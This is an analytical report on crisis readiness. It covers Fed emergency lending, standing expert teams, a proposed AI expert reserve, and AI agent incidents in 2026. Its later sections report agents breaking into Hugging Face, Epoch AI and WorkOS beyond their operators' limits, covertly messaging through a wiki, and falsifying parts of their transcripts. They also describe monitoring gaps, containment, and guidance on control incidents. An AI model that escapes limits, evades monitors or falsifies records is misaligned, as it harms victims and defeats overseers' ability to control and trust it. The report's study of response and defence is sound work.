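There are other strong explanations for the Fed's response in 2020 besides readiness. Congress gave the Treasury up to $454 billion to back the Fed's lending, and with the Treasury absorbing losses, the Fed could take risks that it might have refused alone. But that money arrived after the Fed had announced the four revived programmes and the two corporate bond facilities, so it cannot explain those decisions. It better explains the size and reach of the later programmes. The initial backing came from an existing Treasury fund, which was itself a standing resource.

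The decision to lend was also politically easier in 2020 than in 2008. In 2008 officials worried that lending would reward firms for reckless bets, but few people blamed airlines or restaurant chains for the pandemic. The Fed might have acted within weeks in 2020 even without its earlier experience, though it would have had fewer programme designs to choose from.

Designs from the last crisis can also fit the next one badly. In 2008 the trouble in commercial paper was concentrated among financial firms and their funding vehicles. In 2020 it was worst among ordinary companies, and cities were in difficulty too. The first version of the Fed's 2020 commercial paper facility copied the 2008 price and left out municipal issuers, but the Fed changed both in less than a week. The Fed also added an exception for issuers whose credit ratings fell after it announced the facility. The revived programmes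 served short-term markets and securities investors, and other borrowers had to wait for new programmes.

### The bank failures of March 2023

Three years later the Fed had much less time. Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian lender to technology firms, announced on Wednesday 8 March 2023 that it had sold bonds at a large loss. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day and were expected to withdraw about $100 billion more on Friday, when regulators closed the bank. On Sunday the Fed announced the Bank Term Funding Program, which was ready to lend on Monday morning.

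Rising interest rates had cut the market value of safe government-backed bonds, and the discount window lends only against market value, minus a safety margin. A bank holding a bond with a face value of $100 and a price of $85 could borrow less than $85 there. The new programme lent the full $100 for up to a year, backed by $25 billion from the Treasury. Everything else came from the discount window. The Reserve Banks opened a second collateral account for each bank that already had one, banks enrolled by sending a standard email, and a bank with its papers in order could have the money in as little as 15 minutes.

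This is the best evidence in the Fed's recent history that standing capacity shortens the delivery lag, and it is consistent with the figures for 2020. It is weaker evidence that the programme stopped the panic, because the government guaranteed all deposits at two failed banks on the same Sunday, and Arseneau and colleagues, who work for the Fed, do not try to separate the two effects. Banks also used an older tool, the discount window, where borrowing rose from $4.6 billion on 9 March to $152.9 billion on 15 March, according to Brookings' *What did the Fed do after Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank*.

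Designing a programme over a weekend caused problems. Banks could pledge only bonds they had owned on 12 March, but the Fed did not require them to certify this until August. The interest rate followed market forecasts, and by the end of 2023 it had fallen below the rate the Fed pays banks on their reserves, so some banks borrowed for profit. The Fed closed that gap in January 2024. Borrowers eventually repaid every loan.

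Borrowers' preparation also mattered. Bank Director (2024) reports that Silicon Valley Bank was not set up to use the discount window and that Signature Bank, which failed two days later, had no approved collateral to pledge. Better preparation would probably not have saved them, since First Republic borrowed $109 billion from the window and failed anyway. But only about half of the country's 9,800 banks and credit unions had a discount window account when the new programme began. Regulators have since urged banks to test their access regularly, according to American Banker's *Fed to wind down emergency lending facility in March*.

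## Standing teams of trained experts

In March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank had access to an emergency lender but was not set up to use it in time. Similarly, a country may have all the experts an emergency calls for and still lose days finding them, checking whether they may see secret information and getting them to work together. A standing team does this work beforehand, but somebody has to pay for it even in years without an emergency.

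### Why strangers work slowly

In 1974 the FBI received a letter, later found to be a hoax, that threatened to set off a nuclear bomb in Boston. The US government employed many physicists who could recognise such a bomb, but no team had the job of searching a city for one. Officials put a group together, flew it in and rented vans to carry hidden radiation detectors, but nobody had brought the tools to install them.

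The Morris worm caused similar confusion in November 1988. A graduate student released a program that copied itself across the early internet and, by the usual estimate, overloaded about 6,000 of its 60,000 computers. Researchers at several universities analyzed the worm overnight and wrote fixes. But many sites had disconnected to protect themselves, so they could not receive the emails explaining how to stop it. Sites whose researchers had one another's telephone numbers recovered sooner.

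Surgery provides better evidence that familiarity matters. The economists Robert Huckman and Gary Pisano studied heart surgeons in Pennsylvania who operated at more than one hospital. A surgeon's patients died less often at a hospital where the surgeon had recently operated more, but extra operations elsewhere made little difference. Much of the surgeons' skill evidently depended on the people and equipment around them. An unfamiliar team probably loses even more time in an emergency, which is far less routine than a heart operation.

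Some teams also need security clearances to see classified information. Investigators check each candidate's finances, foreign contacts and past, which usually takes months.

### Three ways to keep a team

The United States has used three models for standing teams of experts. The table gives each model's size, cost and call-out time. The published budgets cover much more than the teams, so they show only the scale of the spending around them.

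| | Epidemic Intelligence Service | Nuclear Emergency Support Team | CERT Coordination Center |
|---|---|---|---|
| Began | 1951 | 1974 | 1988 |
| Ordinary work | Routine outbreaks | Jobs at nuclear laboratories | Handling reports of software flaws |
| Size | 50 to 80 recruits a year, for two years each | Up to about 600 people, usually under 50 per call-out | A small staff, with about 100 outside experts on call at the start |
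| Cost | Part of about $71 million for all CDC workforce training (2023) | Part of about $440 million for nuclear counterterrorism and incident response (2023) | Small part of a contract worth up to $1.73 billion over five years (2015) |
| Call-out time | About a day | About four hours to departure | Immediate, by telephone |

Alexander Langmuir, the chief epidemiologist at CDC, founded the Epidemic Intelligence Service (EIS) during the Korean War, when officials feared a biological attack. The attack never came, but Langmuir kept his officers in practice by having them investigate food poisoning, polio and whatever else state health departments needed help with.

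Their best-known call-out shows that a fast team can start an investigation quickly but may still have to wait for a laboratory to find the cause. On 2 August 1976 CDC learned that people who had attended a veterans' convention in Philadelphia were dying of pneumonia, and it had officers in Pennsylvania within a day. The officers soon established who was falling ill and where those people had been. But CDC laboratories did not identify the cause, a previously unknown bacterium, until the following January.

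A practised team can also start with a wrong assumption. In October 2001 somebody posted anthrax spores to the US Senate. CDC's investigators believed that a sealed envelope could not release enough spores to endanger postal workers. Officials therefore gave antibiotics to Senate staff but not at first to workers at the sorting office that had handled the letter, and two of those workers died.

The health department has twice tried to dismiss EIS officers. In February 2025, managers told the first-year officers, about half of the corps, that they would lose their jobs, then reversed the decision within days. In October 2025, during a government shutdown, about 1,300 CDC staff, including EIS officers, received layoff notices. The department blamed an error and almost immediately withdrew about 700 of the notices, including the officers'.

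The cuts that did take effect affected the specialists the officers rely on. In April 2025 the department eliminated CDC's lead-poisoning team. Milwaukee had just asked for an EIS-style investigation of lead in its schools, and CDC refused because it no longer had the staff to support one. The dismissals may also have discouraged good applicants. In November 2026 CDC's director, Erica Schwartz, said morale at the agency was at an all-time low.

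The Nuclear Emergency Support Team, created after the Boston hoax, consists mostly of scientists and engineers who work at weapons laboratories such as Los Alamos. Their regular jobs keep their knowledge current and their clearances valid, so the team itself pays mainly for equipment, exercises and time on call.

After the Fukushima nuclear accident in March 2011, the US Energy Department sent 33 people and almost eight tonnes of equipment to Japan. The team set out three days after the earthquake. Its planned departure time of four hours starts from the order to go, so it excludes any delay in giving that order. The team began measuring radiation from the air three days after setting out, and American officials passed the first maps to the Japanese government within days. The Japanese officials who received the maps neither published them nor used them to direct the evacuation, and some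 residents fled towards the worst contamination.

In 2006 GAO warned that the Energy Department kept much of its specialist equipment and staff at two bases that lacked strong protection, so an attack on one of them could have disabled part of the response.

The CERT Coordination Center handles most emergencies remotely. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, set it up at Carnegie Mellon University within weeks of the Morris worm, as the single place to call about an attack on the internet. The staff knew whom to call at each network and software company. On the afternoon of Friday 26 March 1999, they began receiving reports of Melissa, a virus that spread by email, and the next day they published instructions for stopping it.

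In January 2003, the Slammer worm infected about 90% of the vulnerable computers on the internet within ten minutes, far too fast for a response that took a day. The centre had warned of the flaw six months earlier, and Microsoft had released a patch, but thousands of owners had not installed it. The staff's useful work against such a fast attack was the warning, but they had no power to make anyone follow it.

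### What an idle team costs

Suppose an emergency requires 200 expert-days of work, which 40 experts could finish in five days. A permanent expert costs $400,000 a year. A reservist costs $50,000 a year for training, vetting and a retainer, but arrives three days late. These figures are invented, and the costs exclude pay during the emergency.

The result depends on whether the experts can divide the work evenly. In the last column of the table, ten people must first spend three days finding out what is wrong, and extra people cannot speed this up.

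| Arrangement | Yearly cost | Finished on day, if the work divides evenly | Finished on day, if diagnosis comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 permanent experts | $16 million | 5 | 7.25 |
| 40 reservists | $2 million | 8 | 10.25 |
| 10 permanent experts and 30 reservists | $5.5 million | 7.25 | 7.25 |
| 40 experts hired after the crisis begins, taking 90 days | None | 95 | 97.25 |

The full permanent team costs $14 million a year more than the reserve and saves three days in each emergency. With one emergency every five years, the government pays an extra $70 million for those three days, or about $23 million a day. With two emergencies a year, it pays about $2.3 million a day. Permanent teams therefore make the most sense where emergencies are frequent or a day's delay is very expensive.

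If the work divides evenly, the mixed team costs as much per day saved as the permanent one. But if diagnosis comes first, the mixed team finishes as soon as the permanent team at about a third of the cost, because the other 30 permanent experts would have spent the first three days waiting. Most real emergencies are probably closer to the second case, since a team can seldom divide the work before it knows what has happened.

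The calculation gives no value to the work a permanent expert does between emergencies. EIS officers would be worth their cost even without a major epidemic, because someone has to investigate ordinary outbreaks. Experts can be kept busy this way only if the danger they prepare for also occurs often on a small scale. There are no routine cases of nuclear terrorism to practise on, which is a good reason for the nuclear team to borrow people from other jobs.

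### Hiring experts for an AI emergency

Surge capacity is the extra people or equipment that responders can add at short notice. *Building AI Surge Capacity* (O'Brien, Williams and colleagues, 2025) examined whether the US government could bring in outside AI specialists fast enough in a national security crisis. It concluded that the government has some capable teams, but they are small and overstretched, and most of the relevant experts work outside it.

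In one of their seven scenarios, power grid operators suspect that a foreign state has planted a hidden weakness in the AI system that protects the grid from cyberattack. The system has stopped reporting one kind of intrusion, but the operators cannot switch it off without disrupting the power supply. Specialists would have to look for the hidden trigger inside the model and design a way for people to override the system, while keeping the electricity on. Few people know enough about both AI models and the grid to do this.

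The full report, which the Institute for Law & AI helped to write, found that even the faster hiring routes routinely take three to six months. One route, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, lets an agency borrow people from universities and share the cost of their salaries, but it doesn't cover people from for-profit companies. A second lets agencies appoint company staff as consultants, but consultants may not do work that regular employees already do. A third, Schedule A, permits a wider range of work but has no arrangement for sharing the cost.

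Many candidates would also need security clearances. A Secret clearance typically takes several months, and one for the most sensitive intelligence takes six months to more than a year. Only US citizens can obtain them, which excludes many AI researchers working in America. Past drug use disqualifies or discourages others.

These findings rest on interviews and legal analysis, and nobody has timed a real call-up. The organisations behind the report also work on AI risks and want the government to do more about them. In a severe crisis officials would surely speed up the process for some people, for example with interim clearances, but a process that normally takes months would have to become dozens of times faster to help in an emergency lasting days.

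The researchers' most ambitious proposal is a National AI Reserve Corps, whose members the government would vet and clear in advance. Reservists would keep their jobs, train together and join the government for short periods, with pay and job protection like those of military reservists. The researchers also suggest "zero-hour" contracts, which would keep experts on retainer so that an agency could call on them immediately. Contracts avoid the hiring rules, but large ones take a long time to set up, and the researchers doubt contracts would fill every gap.

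A reserve has an advantage in AI that it lacks in slower fields, because its members keep working at the companies where the most advanced work happens. An expert who left one for a quiet government post would soon be out of date. A reservist's employer pays to keep that knowledge current, as the weapons laboratories do for the nuclear team. But the government owns those laboratories, whereas an AI company can refuse to release its staff. O'Brien and colleagues expect companies to resist most during a crisis, when they need the same people themselves. Even a long reserve list could therefore provide few people when they are needed.

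### The reserve ordered in 2026

The United States had considered a similar reserve before. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body that Congress had created, proposed a National Reserve Digital Corps, whose civilian specialists would have worked for the government at least 38 days a year. In 2021 and 2023, members of Congress introduced bills to create such a corps, but neither passed.

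President Trump took up the idea on 5 June 2026 in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers an "AI National Security Strategic Reserve" of experts from outside government who would help "as needed". The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, had 120 days, until 3 October, to "initiate efforts to establish" the reserve. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes the memorandum as "establishing" it, but OPM could meet the deadline without recruiting anyone.

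The memorandum does not set the reserve's size, pay or call-out time, and provides no money. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *America’s Military Is Racing to Integrate AI. Does It Have the Talent?* (2026) criticises the reserve for lacking both appropriations and a law that would let it survive a change of president. The group, which campaigns on AI policy, wants Congress to create its own reserve, with members' clearances processed in advance. Vinh Nguyen, a former National Security Agency official, also urged Congress to fund AI talent by law, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* (2026).

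The criticism is fair, since a reserve must pay for vetting and exercises every year. But funding from Congress would not protect the reserve from cuts. Congress has funded the Epidemic Intelligence Service for more than seventy years, and the service's officers still received two rounds of dismissal notices in 2025.

The reserve does not appear to have any members yet. On 1 December 2026 OPM accidentally published a draft recruitment page and soon took it down. Wolfram (2026), in *Trump team accidentally leaks website for DOGE style AI emergency*, summarises the Washington Sun's screenshot-based account of the page. Volunteers would keep their jobs and advise the Defense Department in emergencies. They would have to be US citizens with security clearances. If applicants must already hold a clearance, the reserve will avoid the long wait for clearances but exclude most of the experts it is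 meant to reach.

Wolfram also quotes Loren DeJonge Schulman of the Federation of American Scientists, who argued that the government needs more than a "band aid" of outside advisers. More than a thousand people had left the cybersecurity agency CISA. She has a strong point, because somebody inside the government must notice the emergency, call the right reservists and give them access to the affected systems. In the worked example, the ten permanent experts do this.

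The government has had more success with full-time recruits. Its Tech Force, a two-year programme for engineers, had brought in about 500 people by November 2026 (Robles, 2026, *Kupor teases department-specific Tech Force tracks*). They work across many agencies rather than as an emergency team, but some could become the permanent core that a reserve needs.

### When the experts work for the company

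AI reservists will often have a conflict of interest that EIS officers investigating a virus and physicists searching for a terrorist's bomb do not. If a company's AI agent causes an emergency, the people who understand the agent best work for that company, and many of them own part of it. They have a reason to blame the customer or to play down a fault that would delay the next product.

Federal law makes it a crime for government employees to take part in matters that affect their own finances or their employer's, unless they have a waiver or exemption. The law also covers people with the temporary status of "special government employee", which the draft page proposed for reservists. DOGE, the cost-cutting programme that Elon Musk led in 2025, used the same status and drew heavy criticism over ethics. Officials said reservists would never advise on matters tied to their own employers, but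 OPM was still working on the detailed rules in December.

Such a rule could remove much of the reserve just when the government needs it. Suppose a reserve has 100 members, with 25 from each of three leading AI companies and 25 from universities, non-profit groups and national laboratories. If an incident occurs at one company, excluding its staff leaves 75 people. Staff of the other two companies may also have a conflict, because their employers could gain customers if investigators blame a rival. Excluding them too leaves 25 people, who would need eight days to do the 200 expert-days of work that 40 people could finish in five.

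The conflicts of interest are also hard to remove. O'Brien and colleagues point out that experts are unlikely to sell their shares for a few weeks' service, and that restrictions on later work could long outlast it. The Army has already faced this problem with Detachment 201, a reserve unit for technology executives. Stan (2026) reports in *Big Tech execs join Army Reserve as conflict concerns grow* that its members include the chief technology officers of Meta and the defence software company Palantir, and that ethics watchdogs have demanded answers.

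One solution is for the company's engineers to show investigators how the model works and make urgent repairs, while people without a stake in the company decide what went wrong and whether the model is safe to restart. The engineers could still leave things out, so the investigators would need direct access to the records and enough skill to notice omissions. Ethics officials could also review each reservist's shares and employment in advance and list the companies that person may not investigate, so that a commander would know within minutes whom to call.

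The CERT Coordination Center found a more lasting solution by employing its own staff at a university institute that does not sell the software it examines. It works closely with software companies, but its standard policy is to publish a flaw 45 days after receiving the report, whether or not the company has fixed it. Independent AI researchers, such as the outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach in July 2026, could form the core of a similar team. Their jobs give them no ownership stake in AI companies, but they often depend on those companies for access to unreleased models, and a company can withdraw that access after an unwelcome report.

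## How fast the AI incidents of 2026 were found and contained

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its AI models' hacking skills when about 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers. The count comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Agents also entered the systems of several other organisations that year, mostly after going beyond limits their operators had set or thought they had set. These incidents were not planned exercises, so they are a better guide to readiness than a written plan.

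The detection lag is the time between an agent's first harmful action and somebody noticing it. Monitoring shortens this lag. The notification lag is the time between the agent's operator finding out and telling the victim. It depends more on contacts, rules and the operator's willingness to tell the victim. In the table, a dash means that the companies and news reports cited below give no date for that step.

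| Incident | Event (2026) | Discovery | Notice to the victim | Containment | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents, Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 13–16 July by Hugging Face, 20 July by OpenAI | 20 July | 20 July | 16 July |
| Google model, three organisations | May | July | – | May (the model stopped) | 18 September |
| Anthropic models, three organisations | From April | By late July | – | – | 30 July |
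| Meta model | – | By late July | – | – | By August |
| OpenAI agent, Australian healthcare database | – | – | – | – | September |
| Trajectory Labs' agents, Epoch AI | 20 October | 20 October by Epoch AI | 21 October | 2 November | By 16 November |
| Researcher's agent, WorkOS | 25–30 October | 30 October by WorkOS | By 6 November | – | By 6 November |
| Attacker's agents, Chainstack | 26–31 October | 31 October by Chainstack | – | 31 October | By 10 November |

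### Warnings before the Hugging Face breach

In its 26 August technical report, OpenAI describes several earlier chances to act. Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents in a training run exchanging messages and using the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the company's internal network. On-call staff traced the activity to a cybersecurity test and advised that the test did not need to stop.

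The agents carried on until they overloaded an internal server on 4 July. The next day responders discovered that agents had taken control of the server. The responders took it offline within hours. Testing resumed on 7 July after some repairs. On 8 July agents reached the internet again through a different weakness.

Monitoring worked on 27 June, but OpenAI then lost time deciding what to do. A trigger agreed in advance, like those pandemic planners use, could have made that decision faster. OpenAI also failed to pass on what the first team had seen. In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not understand why the agents' messages mattered.

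OpenAI concedes that some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes them as warnings the company missed or failed to act on. But stopping the June test might not have prevented the breach, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face came from tests launched in July.

### How the two companies found the intrusion

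Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, says the company detected it "earlier this week", which is two to five days after the attack began. An AI system that sorts the company's security alerts had connected several suspicious signals. According to OpenAI's reconstruction, the agents took less than 13 hours to get from running code on one part of Hugging Face's systems to administrator access across several groups of servers.

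Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 of the attackers' actions but no suitable AI model ready to analyse it. Its investigators first tried leading commercial models, but safety filters blocked their requests because the filters could not distinguish investigators from attackers. The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers and finished in hours what it says would usually take days. The company now advises others to choose and test such a model before an incident. The attack took place largely over a weekend, when alerts probably took longer to reach a responder. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

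OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. After another alert on 19 July, OpenAI's staff looked again at the cybersecurity test. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved, and Hugging Face confirmed that its intruder had taken two of them. Hugging Face had also found the address of an OpenAI server in its evidence. If the companies had compared technical records on 17 July, they might have connected the test to the intrusion three days sooner.

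Once OpenAI knew, it acted quickly. Early on 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and that day they blocked the test from running. The model behind most of the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. By 23 July the company reported that it had shut down all work using that family of models and locked away their weights, and on 25 July it stopped training the prototype and the models derived from it. On 29 July it found and shut down one more version, which suggests that it had no complete list of where the models were running.

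These stops did not shorten the break-in. Wijk and colleagues found that the attack wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, for reasons they could not establish. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents more than a week later. Being able to pause training helps in an emergency only if the developer knows its model is involved.

OpenAI says that the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the attack as unsafe, but it had not applied them to these tests, which were meant to measure the models' full abilities. If the company's own assessment is right, it was unprepared because it had not decided to use its existing monitoring on the models most likely to need it.

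### Why some incidents went unnoticed for months

In May, Google's Gemini model entered the systems of three organisations during a security test, and Google found out in July, according to Khaleej Times' *Google's Gemini AI carried out cyberattacks, guessed passwords* (2026). The model had stopped on its own in all three cases, apparently because it identified the systems as outside the test. TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing* reports that Google learned of the intrusions from Irregular, the Israeli company that ran the test.

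Irregular, the tester, notified all the affected AI companies in late July. The Indian Express' *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* links Irregular to incidents that Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed. Anthropic reported three breaches on 30 July, and Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) dates the tests back to April. Competing developers relied on the same supplier, so a single fault there exposed several of them.

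The victims that noticed quickly had conspicuous intruders. On 20 October about 40 agents began probing the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs a well-known mathematics test for AI models. TecnoAndroid's *Gemini* explains that Trajectory Labs, an AI safety company, had asked the agents for answers to problems that did not exist and told them never to give up. Trajectory Labs identified them as Gemini agents, but Epoch AI has not verified this. Epoch AI noticed the traffic and set up a channel for the agents to message its staff. In three hours it received 487 messages, and the agents sent 36,411 requests to a decoy it had also set up.

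The incident at WorkOS, which sells login software to other companies, occurred while a researcher was testing an automated hacking tool called ARTEX. A WorkOS employee noticed unusually heavy use of an internal application on 30 October, five days after the first unauthorised access. By then the agent had finished copying data in bulk, according to Origo's *Kiszabadult a tesztkörnyezetéből egy mesterséges intelligencia, majd hackertámadást hajtott végre* (2026).

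Fast discovery is only modest evidence of good preparation, because thousands of requests are easier to notice than a few logins. Even heavy activity goes unnoticed if nobody is watching. TechSpot reports that OpenAI agents used an obscure German programming wiki as a message board for about six weeks. Outside researchers discovered this months later and reconstructed about 18,000 posts.

Operators were often better placed than victims to notice incidents because they had records of what their agents had done. Trajectory Labs learned of the October incident by rereading its agents' transcripts. The records existed in time, but a person or a tool had to be reading them.

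### Telling the victim

Even an operator with better monitoring may not disclose what it finds, and a victim that hears late may leave the same weakness open to other intruders. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection, and Trajectory Labs told Epoch AI the next morning. Google says it made sure the three organisations knew but gives no date, and the public learned of the breaches from the *Wall Street Journal* on 18 September, about eight weeks after Google did. In the Australian case, ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* reports that an OpenAI agent hacked a national healthcare database while doing research, and that this emerged in September.

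Prompt notice did not help Epoch AI much. It and Trajectory Labs agreed to continue the tests on a copy of the website, but on 23 October some agents reached the real one again. From 26 October Epoch AI took part in further tests knowing that the agents would have internet access. GeekWeek's *Niewinny asystent?* dates the suspension of all the tests to 2 November. Tom's Hardware's *Google perd le contrôle de ses IA Gemini* reports that Trajectory Labs admitted it should have asked for permission at the start, which would also have given it a contact at Epoch AI before anything went wrong. The case was public by 16 November, when BleepingComputer covered it, according to AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*.

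Comparing records from both sides of an incident also helps. The researcher whose agent had entered WorkOS came forward, and Menow's *Un agent IA a accédé aux données de WorkOS* describes how an independent investigation firm compared his logs with the company's. WorkOS could name the cause on 6 November, a week after it noticed the intrusion.

A standing reporting channel can be much faster. Security researchers who broke into OpenAI's systems in July reported the flaws through its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for such reports. OpenAI reportedly fixed the problem within 14 hours of the report, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools*. The researchers knew where to send their report, whereas an AI company whose agent has entered a stranger's system must first find somebody there to tell.

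The security company Manifold has listed 59 public incidents between July 2025 and September 2026 in which AI agents did harm their operators had not intended. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports a median of 70 days from the first action to public disclosure. That figure combines the time taken to detect an incident with the time taken to decide to publish it, so it doesn't show which took longer. It also excludes undisclosed incidents, and Manifold sells products for this problem. The Hugging Face breach became public in five days because the victim announced it.

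### Outside investigators

OpenAI brought in Wijk and Cotra of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They arrived on 29 July, nine days after OpenAI linked its agents to the breach, expecting to stay two days. OpenAI invited them back twice, partly because they had pointed out gaps in the data, and they spent six days there in total.

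The investigators examined more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning and actions. The agents seemed to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how OpenAI's test was scored. Nobody could have established this from Hugging Face's logs alone, so the transcripts OpenAI had already stored were valuable. However, agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, so the transcripts were not fully reliable. The investigators also had to leave much of the reading to AI tools that were often unreliable.

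METR took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. But OpenAI chose which dates the investigators could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. The investigators' remit did not cover OpenAI's own investigation and repairs, so the dates of its warnings and decisions come from OpenAI's own account. A security firm hired by OpenAI helped check some of the key findings in that account.

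The investigators published on 26 August, four weeks after they arrived. The Decoder reports that METR thinks a full inquiry into such an incident could take weeks or months, though a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner. If access had been agreed in advance, outside experts could have started on 20 July, but that would still have been too late to help stop the attack.

### Limited harm, and software that nobody can recall

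The harm was small compared with what an AI emergency could involve. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's finding that the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets. WorkOS lost business contacts and records of sales conversations. Several of the incidents began in tests, and OpenAI had switched off some of its models' safeguards for the test that led to the Hugging Face attack, so these incidents may overstate how often public products behave this way. But incidents also happen in ordinary company work. In March, an agent used inside Meta exposed company and user data to unauthorized employees, according to The Hacker News.

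OpenAI could also stop the agents because they ran on computers it controlled. Software is harder to contain once it has spread, as happened with ARTEX, a tool that directs AI models. Its author published it in July 2026 for authorised security testing, and criminals soon adopted it. Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026) reports that the author withdrew the code after the security firm CrowdStrike linked it to a breach on 7 October, but other users had already made more than 12,000 copies. An open-weight model is just as hard to recall.

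Later that month an attacker used ARTEX against Chainstack, which runs computer infrastructure for blockchain companies. The Block's *Chainstack says AI-powered security breach exposed customer data; threat now contained* (2026) dates the first entry to 26 October and its detection to 31 October, when Chainstack cut off access. In another attack with the tool, Microsoft saw an agent go from searching for leaked passwords to stealing data in five minutes. Containment depended on the monitoring and access controls that each victim already had, because no developer could have ended either attack by pausing its training.

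## Plans and institutions for an AI emergency

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, no US agency had published guidance on what a company should do when its own model attacks someone. The US government has since written some, and a few other governments had started earlier. The table lists the main plans and institutions as of December 2026. An item counts as "tested" if its use in an exercise or a real AI incident is public knowledge, so secret exercises could change some entries.

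| Place | Plan or institution | Status |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Ten practices for AI developers | Written but untested |
| United States | CISA's playbook for attacks on AI systems | Tested in exercises |
| United States | Revised federal guide to incident response | Only announced |
| United States | Super Intelligence Force | Only announced as far as emergencies go |
| United States | Reserve of AI experts | Only announced |
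| China | Emergency guidelines for generative AI | Written but untested |
| European Union | Deadlines for reporting incidents | Written but untested |
| Britain | AI Security Institute | Tested at evaluating models, not at emergency response |
| Australia | Crisis plan for AI | Under debate |
| AI companies | Their own incident plans | Tested by the incidents of 2026 |

### The ten American practices

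The main American plan is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which NIST, NSA and CISA published on 16 October 2026. It is voluntary and meant mainly for companies that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls it the most detailed federal guidance on securing sandboxes, the closed environments in which companies test models.

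| Stage | Practices | Examples of the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls; 2. Staff readiness | Give agents only the access they need; limit messages between agents; hold drills |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring; 4. Protecting the monitors | Watch the model, its software and the network; plant decoys that reveal an escaped agent |
| Respond | 5. Evidence; 6. Shutdown | Save the model's weights and logs; stop the agents involved and pause similar ones |
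| Recover | 7. Checking containment before a restart | Rebuild from clean copies; replay the incident against the new controls |
| Report | 8. Affected parties; 9. Government; 10. The public | Notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised; share near-misses |

Much of this is ordinary security advice, but the agencies also tell developers to assume that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in the set-up. National Law Review lists further precautions, such as treating whatever an agent writes as a possible attack on the system monitoring it. Investigators should also have people verify key facts and cross-check them with models from a different family. That advice would have been useful in the Hugging Face case, where agents had falsified parts of some transcripts.

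Recovery is harder if the incident happened during training, because training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. A developer that resumes training carelessly may reinforce the behaviour that caused the incident. If it penalises only the escapes it detects, the model may learn to hide its escapes. The agencies recommend "training-safe recovery", their term for procedures that avoid both results.

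OpenAI restarted its tests on 7 July after agents had taken over an internal server, and the next day agents reached the internet through a different weakness. Under practice 7, the company would have checked every monitor and shutdown mechanism and replayed the earlier incident before restarting. But a replay tests only the route the agents took last time, so it could have missed the second weakness.

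The agencies wrote the practices after a summer of such incidents, so a good fit with those incidents is weak evidence that the practices will work in the next one. Companies are also free to ignore them, but the lawyers writing in National Law Review expect them to become a benchmark for whether a company acted reasonably, which would give companies a reason to comply.

### What counts as a control incident

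The agencies' definition of a control incident includes breaches of limits the operator never stated. An incident need not harm an outsider or involve hacking. For example, an agent could cause one by moving industrial machinery without permission. The agencies also define a near-miss as an event that stopped short of a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

Besides agents that obey an attacker's hidden commands, the definition leaves out models into which somebody has deliberately built a hidden trigger.

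These exclusions help investigators, who need to know whether the model departed from its instructions or followed someone else's. They are less useful in the first hour, because an agent copying a customer database looks the same from outside either way, and responders may need days with the logs to tell the difference. A company would do better to start the same response in both cases and classify the incident later.

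The agencies advise companies to set criteria and severity scores for incidents, but they also list severity scores as an area for future work. Without a common scale, two companies could rate the same event very differently, and a government could not use their scores to trigger emergency action.

### Why cyber plans fit only partly

American cyber responders already have a standard guide, NIST's Special Publication 800-61, which dates from 2004 and was in its third revision by 2025. *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, a presentation by NIST computer scientist Alex Nelson (2026), sorts incidents by the role AI plays in them. An attack in which an AI system is the victim or target fits the working definition of a cyber incident, while in a control incident the AI system is the source of the harm.

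Responders to a hacked computer usually disconnect it, remove the intruder and restore the machine from a backup. But isolating one machine may not stop an AI agent, which may be using many accounts and services at once, according to a report on a NIST workshop by ExecutiveGov, a news outlet covering US federal agencies. Restoring the agent's software from a backup also restores the same model, with the same tendencies. Investigators may be unable to reproduce the incident, because a model can respond differently under similar conditions.

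Other parts of a cyber plan carry over to an AI emergency, such as cancelling stolen passwords and protecting logs. For Hugging Face, the July attack was an ordinary intrusion, and an ordinary plan mostly fitted it. OpenAI needed a different plan because it had to find out which of its own agents were responsible and stop them.

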